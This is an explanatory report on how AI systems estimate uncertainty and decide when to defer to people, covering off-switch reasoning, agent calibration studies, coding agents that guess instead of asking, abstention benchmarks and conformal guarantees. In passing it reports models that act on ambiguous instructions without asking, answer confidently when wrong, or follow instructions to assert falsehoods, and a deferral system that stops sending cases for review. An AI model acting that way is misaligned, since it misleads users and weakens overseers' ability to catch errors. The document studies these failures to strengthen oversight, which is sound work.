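The off-switch game gives a rough estimate of the losses and gains from a fixed rule of always letting the human decide. Suppose the human is wrong 5% of the time and the system's stated s is 0.5. If that value is accurate, the rule loses about 0.05 per decision. If s should be 2, the rule gains about 0.31. The rule is therefore better on average if there is more than about a 13% chance that the system is this overconfident. The real losses and gains will differ, but errors in the preference model are likely enough to favour a fixed rule of obeying a competent person's order to stop.

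The case for making the system ask before every action is weaker, because human attention is limited. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the allocation of oversight as a separate problem and does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. Obeying stop orders takes no human attention until someone gives one, but it protects people only if they notice the problem in time. *Core Safety Values* also proves that obeying people and benefiting them are logically independent, so a system that always stops on command can still do harm before the command comes.

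## What uncertainty do deployed systems use, and how well does it guide deferral?

Most neural networks in use have a single trained value for each weight and no posterior. Training searches for weights that fit the data well, so the result resembles the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ₙ more than a distribution around it. These networks have no credible intervals that could cover or miss θ*, and the theorems about posteriors apply to them only by analogy.

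The analogy is closest for forecasts, because in large samples a regular model's posterior predictive nearly matches the forecast from a single parameter estimate. A network trained to minimise log-loss also forecasts from a single estimate, so a wrong noise model should make it similarly overconfident. The theory applies less directly to language models, because developers first train them to predict text and then train them again on people's preferences between answers. Lin and colleagues, who reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models, cite evidence that this second stage can make the models' probabilities less accurate.

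### Where the numbers come from

A system that decides when to defer still needs a number to compare with a threshold. The cheapest is the probability that the network gives to its own answer. The last layer computes a score z for each class, or for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

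The temperature T is normally 1, and temperature scaling changes it to the value that gives the best probabilities on held-out data. This temperature rescales the model's outputs, while the temperature of a cold posterior rescales the distribution over weights. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a 20-token answer in which each token has a probability of 95% gets only 36%, even if most of the remaining probability belongs to other wordings of the same answer. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model gives to the word "True".

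Agreement among sampled answers is another common signal. Suppose a model answers a passenger's question about a departure time ten times, with some randomness in each reply. If six replies give 9:05, three give 9:15 and one gives 9:50, the agreement is 60%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and calculates −∑ p log p over the groups, which is 0.90 here and would be 0 if all ten agreed. Measuring agreement requires ten answers instead of one. It is also harder to do for actions because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries can return the same result.

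The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This adds one line of output and works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but the confidence scores it gives tend to be high, round numbers.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities, and it can measure their disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the M individual forecasts from the entropy of the averaged forecast:

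$$H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

If one network gives a 90% chance of a delay and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.37. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

A Bayesian posterior over billions of weights is impractical, according to Lin and colleagues, so researchers restrict it to the last layer or to a low-rank adapter. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means learning 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. The system then treats all the other weights as certain. The Laplace approximation is one way to approximate the posterior over the selected weights. It is a normal distribution centred on their trained values, and its covariance is the inverse curvature of the log-posterior there. With plenty of data and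 an invertible V, this covariance is close to V⁻¹/n, so like the exact posterior, it doesn't account for the gradient variance J.

If every sample or every network gives the same wrong answer, measuring their disagreement will not reveal the error. Ensembles of adapters are especially prone to such shared errors because their members have the same base model. Lin and colleagues add that a posterior over weights leaves out uncertainty about tools and the outside world, such as whether a timetable website is up to date.

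### Unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling is the weakest of these methods when inputs change. Suppose a network with two classes gives scores that differ by 4, a confidence of 98%, but such answers are right only 88% of the time on held-out data. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 corrects this. But if answers with similar scores are right only 60% of the time on unfamiliar inputs, the network's confidence will still be 88%. With two classes, scaling also doesn't change how cases rank by confidence.

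Ensembles can change the ranking, as the average of five networks did on CIFAR-100.

The nearly exact posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was less accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks on corrupted photographs, but slightly better at recognising unfamiliar ones. The second result measures ranking, so it does not show that either method's probabilities were right on unfamiliar photographs. Because the sampler needs so much computation, a plain ensemble is the more realistic choice for most users, at least until approximations that need less computation show the same advantage.

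### Confidence during a long task

A language-model agent works in steps, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They measured calibration by the average gap between these forecasts and actual success rates. They measured ranking by the probability that a step from a successful run had a higher forecast than a step from a failed one, which would be 0.5 if the agents were guessing.

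The first test used 300 questions that an agent had to answer by searching articles. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, got 66% right, with an average calibration gap of 0.125. The forecast was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together reduced the average gap to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

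A more capable model can be less well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72%), but its calibration gap was about twice as large, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step.

Longer tasks gave more extreme results. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents had up to 50 steps to complete chores:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
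| Forecast minus real success rate, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Forecast minus real success rate, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| Ranking score of the forecast | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Ranking score using only the step number | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The Llama agent was more likely to succeed when its confidence was low, so calling a human at low confidence would have picked the wrong runs. Calling one after a set number of steps would have worked much better for both agents, since failing runs tended to be longer.

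Recalibration made the Llama agent's forecasts almost perfectly calibrated, with a gap below 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant at about 11%. Like the regression's constant variance of 0.025, they were right on average but useless for deciding which runs needed help.

The agents also gave a separate confidence for each action. In runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the average confidence in that action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. Only 10% and 8% of these runs succeeded. In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later returned to where it was before the mistake, so a human could often still have helped.

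Multiplying an agent's confidence in individual steps doesn't reliably forecast success on the whole task either. If an agent states 90% confidence in each of four independent steps but is right 75% of the time, the product is 66%, while its chance of getting all four right is 32%. In an experiment with chains of four questions, the calibration gap was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

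Lin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the agents they tested, most of which were small. The experiments also do not separate misspecification from other causes of overconfidence, such as training that rewards confident answers.

### Do coding agents ask or guess?

An agent with incomplete instructions can ask for the missing information and then carry on, which often takes less human effort than handing over the whole task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They created three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks by removing information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated human questions, but the human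 answered only those about a real gap.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, and the share of gaps that it asked about:

| Model | Database: all information given | Database: had to ask | Gaps asked about | Software: all information given | Software: had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
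| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

An agent passed a task only if it resolved every gap, so missing one gap in three was enough to fail most tasks. The benchmark is deliberately harsh. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. The pass rate measures what the human and the system achieve together, but it doesn't account for the human's time. A second score penalised irrelevant questions, which made up about half of Claude's questions about databases and three quarters of its questions about software.

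Some agents held a wrong belief and never noticed a gap, while others recognised their uncertainty and made the error anyway. Better uncertainty estimates would help only the first kind, because the second already had a warning and didn't act on it. Training can improve this behaviour. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions about more of the gaps, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks.

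Dividing the work between agents also helps. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to spot missing information and another to write code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions.

A practitioner's summary of the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives figures on how well the system chose when to ask. The system asked on 68.8% of tasks. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% for an agent that could not ask. On the tasks where it did ask, the system solved 66%, while the overall figures imply that the other agent solved only about 44%. The system therefore asked mostly on tasks where it needed to.

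Edwards and Schuster call this well-calibrated uncertainty, but the result is about ranking, since the system did not have to state accurate probabilities. The same setup with another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% of tasks but asked questions on 87% of them, with nearly nine questions each time instead of three. If each question takes a developer a few minutes, the Kimi K2.6 system is much worse because it uses far more of the developer's time.

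An agent's decision to ask should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If the harm becomes ten times as great, the highest error rate at which the agent should act without asking a reliable human falls to a tenth. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent configurations on vague instructions for running computer systems, in 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. Cues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected the agents' behaviour. The agents most often acted on the wrong target because the instruction did not make clear which one the user meant, which an agent may not know even when it is quite sure how to carry out the action.

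*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore asks the model for separate numbers for its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The paper tests this by removing details such as colour or material from half of a set of shopping tasks and scoring whether the agent asks about those tasks but not the others.

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models question simulated users about 341 software projects and then write down the requirements. Asking questions improved the requirements, but the models that asked the most effective questions did not always write the best requirements. Results also varied with the type of user, and conversations with vague users were long and revealed little.

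### Declining to answer

Chatbots have a simpler choice, to answer a question or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of all questions, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on fewer than 5%.

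Suppose a reliable human answers every question a model leaves unanswered, with a loss of 1 for each review and 10 for each error. The average loss would be about 2.3 with Fable 5.1 and 0.8 with Gemini 4 Carbon, although Fable answers more questions correctly. The test's scoring rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, but these losses justify answering only above 90%, so even a model with a good score might answer too often for this use.

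Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, was also better at answering correctly than at recognizing when not to answer. According to the newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy on this benchmark but 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent models to follow instructions to assert something false, even when it has the correct information. This matters for any deferral rule based on stated confidence, because an operator's instructions can change what the model states without changing the information it has.

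Training can also teach models to decline questions. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained small models to abstain on questions flagged by a signal of doubt, without using labelled answers. It then plotted the error rate among answered questions against the share answered. Using the signal to choose which questions to answer lowered the area under this curve by 7% to 28% for three Llama models and by 17% to 26% for three Qwen models, with larger gains for larger models. The area measures how well the signal ranks questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong. The trained models corrected about seven errors for every right answer they gave up, which would be worthwhile under most weightings of errors against lost answers.

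### When people review the deferred cases

Deferral is already routine in online content moderation. Nalisnick and colleagues describe how a model usually detects clearly prohibited material and passes ambiguous cases to human reviewers, who can use cultural context to decide. Such a system can learn from reviewers' decisions only on the cases it sends them.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show why that is a problem. Their system uses agreement among sampled answers and learns from expert reviews how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. Suppose that answers with 90% agreement are right 80% of the time. There is a 33% chance that the first five reviewed answers will all be right. A system that relied on that record alone would stop deferring such cases and receive no more reviews of them. Further use would then not correct its overconfidence,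 even though the model's real accuracy is easy to measure. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviews accumulate.

They also count the loss from making cases wait for review. If an error is a loss of 10 and one more review is a loss of 1, the system should defer when its accuracy is below 90%. If the experts are already behind, and waiting brings the total loss from deferring another case to 3, it should defer only below 70%. In an experiment with medical questions, ignoring the queue did no harm when the experts could clear each case before the next arrived, but it raised the total loss when they fell behind.

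This measures the combined loss of the human and the system, which is what a hospital would want to know. But the experiment assumes that experts are always right, and medical questions with known answers are much simpler than real patients' cases. Real reviewers also tire, as the mammogram study suggests, so a simulated queue can make deferral look better than it would be in a clinic.

Better calibration does not necessarily help people either. Nalisnick and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a system's answer and its confidence before making their own decision. In one, people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was deliberately too high or too low than when it was accurate. In another, seeing a confidence score helped, but calibrating the score made no difference.

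One explanation is that people have information the system lacks. Suppose a system gives each of a set of connections an 80% chance of being safe, and 80% of them are. The share might be 95% when the dispatcher has heard of no problems and 65% when the dispatcher has heard of some. The 80% forecast is calibrated overall, but it is too low in the first case and too high in the second, when the dispatcher most needs an accurate number.

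## What keeps a deferral rule sound when the model is wrong?

A user can compare a system's stated confidence with recorded outcomes without knowing why the two differ. Several methods use such a comparison to provide a guarantee that holds even when the model is wrong. The guarantee holds only on average, and it assumes that future cases resemble the recorded ones.

### Split conformal prediction

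Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, sets the width of a forecast interval from the size of past errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, called split conformal prediction:

1. Fit the model on part of the data and keep n other cases for calibration.
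2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the outcome y is far from what the model forecasts for the input x.
3. Compute the score of every calibration case and sort the scores.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the cutoff q̂, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the target error rate.
5. For a new case, report every outcome whose score is no higher than the cutoff:

$$C(x)=\{\,y: s(x,y)\le \hat q\,\}.$$

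With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, k is 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being within the cutoff. This is true whether or not the model is correct, as long as the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. For the chance to be exactly 90%, there must also be no tied scores.

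For the irregular train, the score could be the distance between the delay and the forecast. The model's own 90% interval extends about 1.6 minutes on either side of the forecast, but with plenty of calibration days the conformal interval extends the correct 3.3 minutes. For the punctual train, the conformal interval shrinks to 0.8 minutes.

Conformal prediction can also be applied to a full Bayesian forecast, using the negative posterior predictive density as the score. The set then contains the most probable outcomes under the forecast, but the calibration cases determine how many of them to include. Angelopoulos and Bates note that under certain technical assumptions these sets have the smallest average size of any conformal sets with the same coverage. If the model is wrong, the coverage still holds but the sets may be larger than necessary. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian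 Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, prefer that wrong assumptions lead to larger sets rather than lower coverage.

A forecast can have correct coverage and still have the wrong shape. For the train with exponential delays, the 90% conformal interval around the mean runs from −0.3 to 2.3 minutes, so every delay outside it is longer than 2.3 minutes.

Conformal prediction also needs outcomes that someone eventually observes. Nobody observes θ*, so the method cannot repair a credible interval for it in the same way. Calibrating on examples with known values can sometimes solve this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (Aditi and Becker, 2026) applies conformal prediction to fidelity, a measure of how close a quantum device's state is to the intended one. The intervals stayed valid in settings where traditional methods failed, and the version that calibrated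 separately within ranges of fidelity worked best.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the actual coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it is usually between 88% and 92%.

### Certifying a threshold

A user who lets a system defer mainly wants to know how often it is wrong on the cases it keeps. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the user can measure this directly on held-out cases. Suppose the system would have kept 59 of them and got them all right. If its real error rate were 5% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 kept cases without an error support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

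If there are k errors in m automated decisions, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the error rate r at which

$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(m,r)\le k\big)=\delta,$$

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With one error, it takes 93 decisions to support a rate below 5%. To support the 1% limit on missed connections, the train system would need 299 decisions without an error.

This calculation fails if the user tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true error rate of 5%, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests of neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so the actual figure is lower but can still be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, which is valid however the tests are related. With 20 thresholds, it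 raises the required number of error-free decisions from 59 to 117.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small language model answered 1,218 test questions with an error rate of 7.3%, but made no errors among its 427 most confident answers. If someone had fixed that cutoff beforehand, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for these answers would be 0.7%. Allowing for all 1,218 possible cutoffs raises the limit to 2.3%, which is still useful but more than three times as high.

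Small calibration sets often cannot certify anything. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven models on two question sets, using 200 calibration questions from each. The models stated their confidence as whole numbers, and the procedure corrected for testing multiple thresholds. Only three of the 22 model-task combinations received a certificate with a 20% limit on errors, and none did with a 10% limit. Gemma3-12B failed to qualify even at 20%, although it answered 89% of the science test questions correctly, so failing to receive a certificate does not prove that a system is unsafe.

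### Learn-then-test and conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of test to other losses and to rules with several settings. For each setting, the user tests the hypothesis that the expected loss is above the limit α, and keeps the setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis. With a correction for the number of tests, the probability that any kept setting has an expected loss above α is at most δ. The user can then pick any of the kept settings, for example the one that defers least.

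Testing thresholds in a fixed order can replace the correction for multiple tests. The user starts with a strict threshold, under which the system defers most cases, and loosens it step by step until a test fails. Each test can use the full δ, because the user can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes. The user must choose the order without looking at the calibration outcomes. The first threshold must also leave enough automated cases to test, since fewer than 59 cannot support a 5% error limit at 95% confidence, even with no errors.

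Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but usually defers less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a loss that never increases as the threshold λ becomes stricter. If B is the largest possible loss and R̂ₙ(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

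The extra term treats the new case as having the worst possible loss. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 99 calibration cases and a 5% target, the method picks the loosest threshold that leaves at most four errors. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets. Learn-then-test instead gives high confidence that the particular threshold the user deploys meets the target.

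This 5% counts errors as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. If the system answers only a tenth of its cases, half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. The error rate among answered cases would be more informative, but the standard proof doesn't apply to it, because that rate can rise when a stricter threshold defers cases the system would have gotten right.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that soundness depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration set. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% accuracy target, the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration data gave accuracy slightly below 90%. Subtracting an estimated instability of 0.006 from the permitted loss raised accuracy to slightly above 90%. Learn-then-test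 was much more conservative.

Even such a small excess can be harmful. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that an excess of β in the expected loss can raise the error rate among automated cases by β divided by the share of cases automated. If the excess is 0.006 and the system automates a tenth of its cases, that error rate can rise by up to 6 percentage points. They also construct an exact example in which choosing the loosest threshold that passes on the calibration data misses the target, even though all cases come from the same distribution.

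Their remedy starts from a safe threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it to automate a limited number of additional calibration cases. The limit depends on the margin between the error rate at the safe threshold and the target error rate. Suppose the target is 10%, there are 1,000 calibration cases, and the safe threshold automates 40% of cases with a 5% error rate. If that margin is known, one version of their formula allows up to 20 more calibration cases, so the automated share could rise from 40% to about 42%. On three sets of questions for language models, the method automated usefully more cases than the safe threshold alone when the margin was large, but was conservative when the margin was small.

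### What the average hides

Suppose a system forecasts delays for the irregular and punctual trains equally often, and assumes a standard deviation of 1 minute for both. A single 90% conformal cutoff is then about 2.6 minutes. The interval contains almost all of the punctual train's delays but only 80% of the irregular train's. Average coverage is 90%, as intended, but the miss rate for the irregular train is twice the stated 10%.

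Calibrating each train separately fixes this, with cutoffs of 3.3 and 0.8 minutes. Each group needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for a 90% interval and many more for a stable one. The user must also know which groups matter. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input without assumptions about the data. With continuous inputs, there may be no calibration case exactly like the new one.

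Guarantees for several overlapping groups are more realistic. Angelopoulos used 1,000 records to adjust predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, so that the average prediction was close to the actual rate for three racial groups and both sexes at once. The estimated instability was 0.002. The adjustment corrects the average bias within each group, but does not bound the error for any one defendant or for a subgroup such as Hispanic women.

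### When future cases differ

Weighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee if only the mix of inputs changes and the user knows how it changed. Suppose the system was calibrated on equal numbers of days from the two trains, but 90% of future requests concern the irregular one. The shared cutoff of 2.6 minutes would cover only 82% of delays. Giving each day from the irregular train a weight of 1.8 and each day from the punctual train a weight of 0.2 makes the calibration set match the new mix. The cutoff rises to 3.2 minutes, and average coverage returns to 90%.

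Weighting by inputs does not help if the same inputs start to produce different outcomes, for example after a timetable change. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for this case:

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Here w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i, and εᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new case. If every distance is 0.05, a 90% guarantee falls to about 80%. Giving recent cases more weight can reduce this loss of coverage, but it also reduces the effective amount of data. If each case has 1% less weight than the next, the whole record is worth only about 200 equally weighted cases, however long it is. In a weather-forecasting example, using a window of recent cases let coverage recover quickly after an abrupt change. Nobody could measure the distances, so there was no formal bound.

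A certificate from one task may also not hold on another. Shen certified Qwen2.5-7B at the 20% limit on science questions, where it answered 93% of cases and got 10.8% of those wrong. The same model received no certificate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The temperature that best calibrated its confidence was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

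A system can change its own data too. Stanton and colleagues note that the usual coverage guarantee does not apply to data from systems that choose which experiment to run next. Deferral has a similar effect if people record correct answers only for deferred cases. The system had low confidence in those cases, so they are a poor guide to the cases it handled itself.

### When human answers are costly or wrong

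Every calibration case needs a correct answer, which often means paying a person to provide it. If that person makes mistakes, the test measures how often the system disagrees with them, instead of how often it is wrong. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and the reviewer on 5%, independently. They disagree on 6.8% of questions, so a sound system would probably fail a 5% error limit. If both tend to make the same mistakes, disagreement could understate the system's error rate and let an unsound system pass.

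A limit on the system's errors also doesn't cover what happens after it defers. If the system answers 60% of cases with a 5% error rate and people get 10% of the rest wrong, 7% of all decisions are wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore evaluates the system and its human review together, including the cost of review.

Calibration is harder when people also make mistakes, because a stricter threshold can increase the loss by passing a person a case that they get wrong and the system would have got right. Conformal risk control can still work if the user replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. But if people are often wrong, this may leave no threshold that meets the target. Learn-then-test doesn't need this change, as long as the calibration data include both the person's answer and the correct one.

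### Model checks and random audits

Different checks reveal different failures, so a user needs more than one:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare V with J | Credible intervals that are too narrow for θ* | A θ* that is not the quantity of interest |
| Count how often stated intervals contain new outcomes | Predictive overconfidence on average | Errors that cancel out between groups |
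| Repeat the count within groups | Groups for which confidence is too high | Groups that nobody thought to examine |
| Simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with real data | A wrong noise level, or too few long delays | Features left out of the comparison |
| Compare new inputs with calibration inputs | Unfamiliar cases or a changed mix | Familiar inputs with new outcomes |
| Audit random cases that the system did not defer | Confident errors, including new ones | Rare errors, unless the audit is large |
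| Give some deferred cases to a second person | Mistakes by the first reviewer | Mistakes that both people make |

Conformal prediction can help detect unfamiliar inputs. The user scores how unusual each input looks and flags any that score above a cutoff set using ordinary calibration cases, which limits the average rate of false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates used this method to detect toxic online comments. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless comments, it flagged 70% of the toxic ones.

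Audits of automated cases are the most direct protection against confident errors, since no one would otherwise look at these cases. The system described earlier stopped deferring answers with 90% agreement after five correct reviews, although such answers were right only 80% of the time. If people audited a random 5% of these answers, they would review 50 of the next 1,000 and find about ten errors, which is more than enough to reveal the problem.

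Reviewers must select cases for audit at random, or at least with known probabilities. If they audit high-stakes cases more often, they can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each error by the inverse of its case's chance of selection, so an error in a case with a 10% chance counts as ten. Rare errors take larger audits to find. If 5% of automated decisions are wrong, a random audit of 59 has a 95% chance of catching at least one error, but if 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires auditing 2,995. Users who repeat an audit every month and renew the certificate whenever the audit passes also need to correct for the number of attempts.

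### How these tools compare with safe-Bayes

Conformal methods and threshold tests bound a system's errors without improving its predictions, whereas safe-Bayes is designed to improve the posterior itself. In the regression with many easy points, a conformal wrapper around ordinary Bayes would have given intervals with the right average coverage, but centred on poor predictions and therefore wider than necessary. Safe-Bayes improved the predictions but provides no bound on how often they are wrong. It also leaves the forecast for the irregular train overconfident, while conformal prediction corrects the width of the forecast interval.

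A user can both fit the model with safe-Bayes and calibrate the deferral rule on separate data. The main drawback is that the calibration cases are then unavailable for fitting. The combination still does not identify which inputs are hard. In the regression, a 90% conformal interval of constant width would cover all the easy outcomes but only 80% of the hard ones.

A second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors could supply the missing information. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues used such a model to decide when a system should decline to predict a household's medical spending. They used 3,946 calibration households to choose a threshold that kept the average squared error among the remaining predictions below a set limit with 90% confidence. That guarantee does not depend on either model being right. If the second model is poor, the system has to decline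 more often, or no threshold can be shown to meet the limit.
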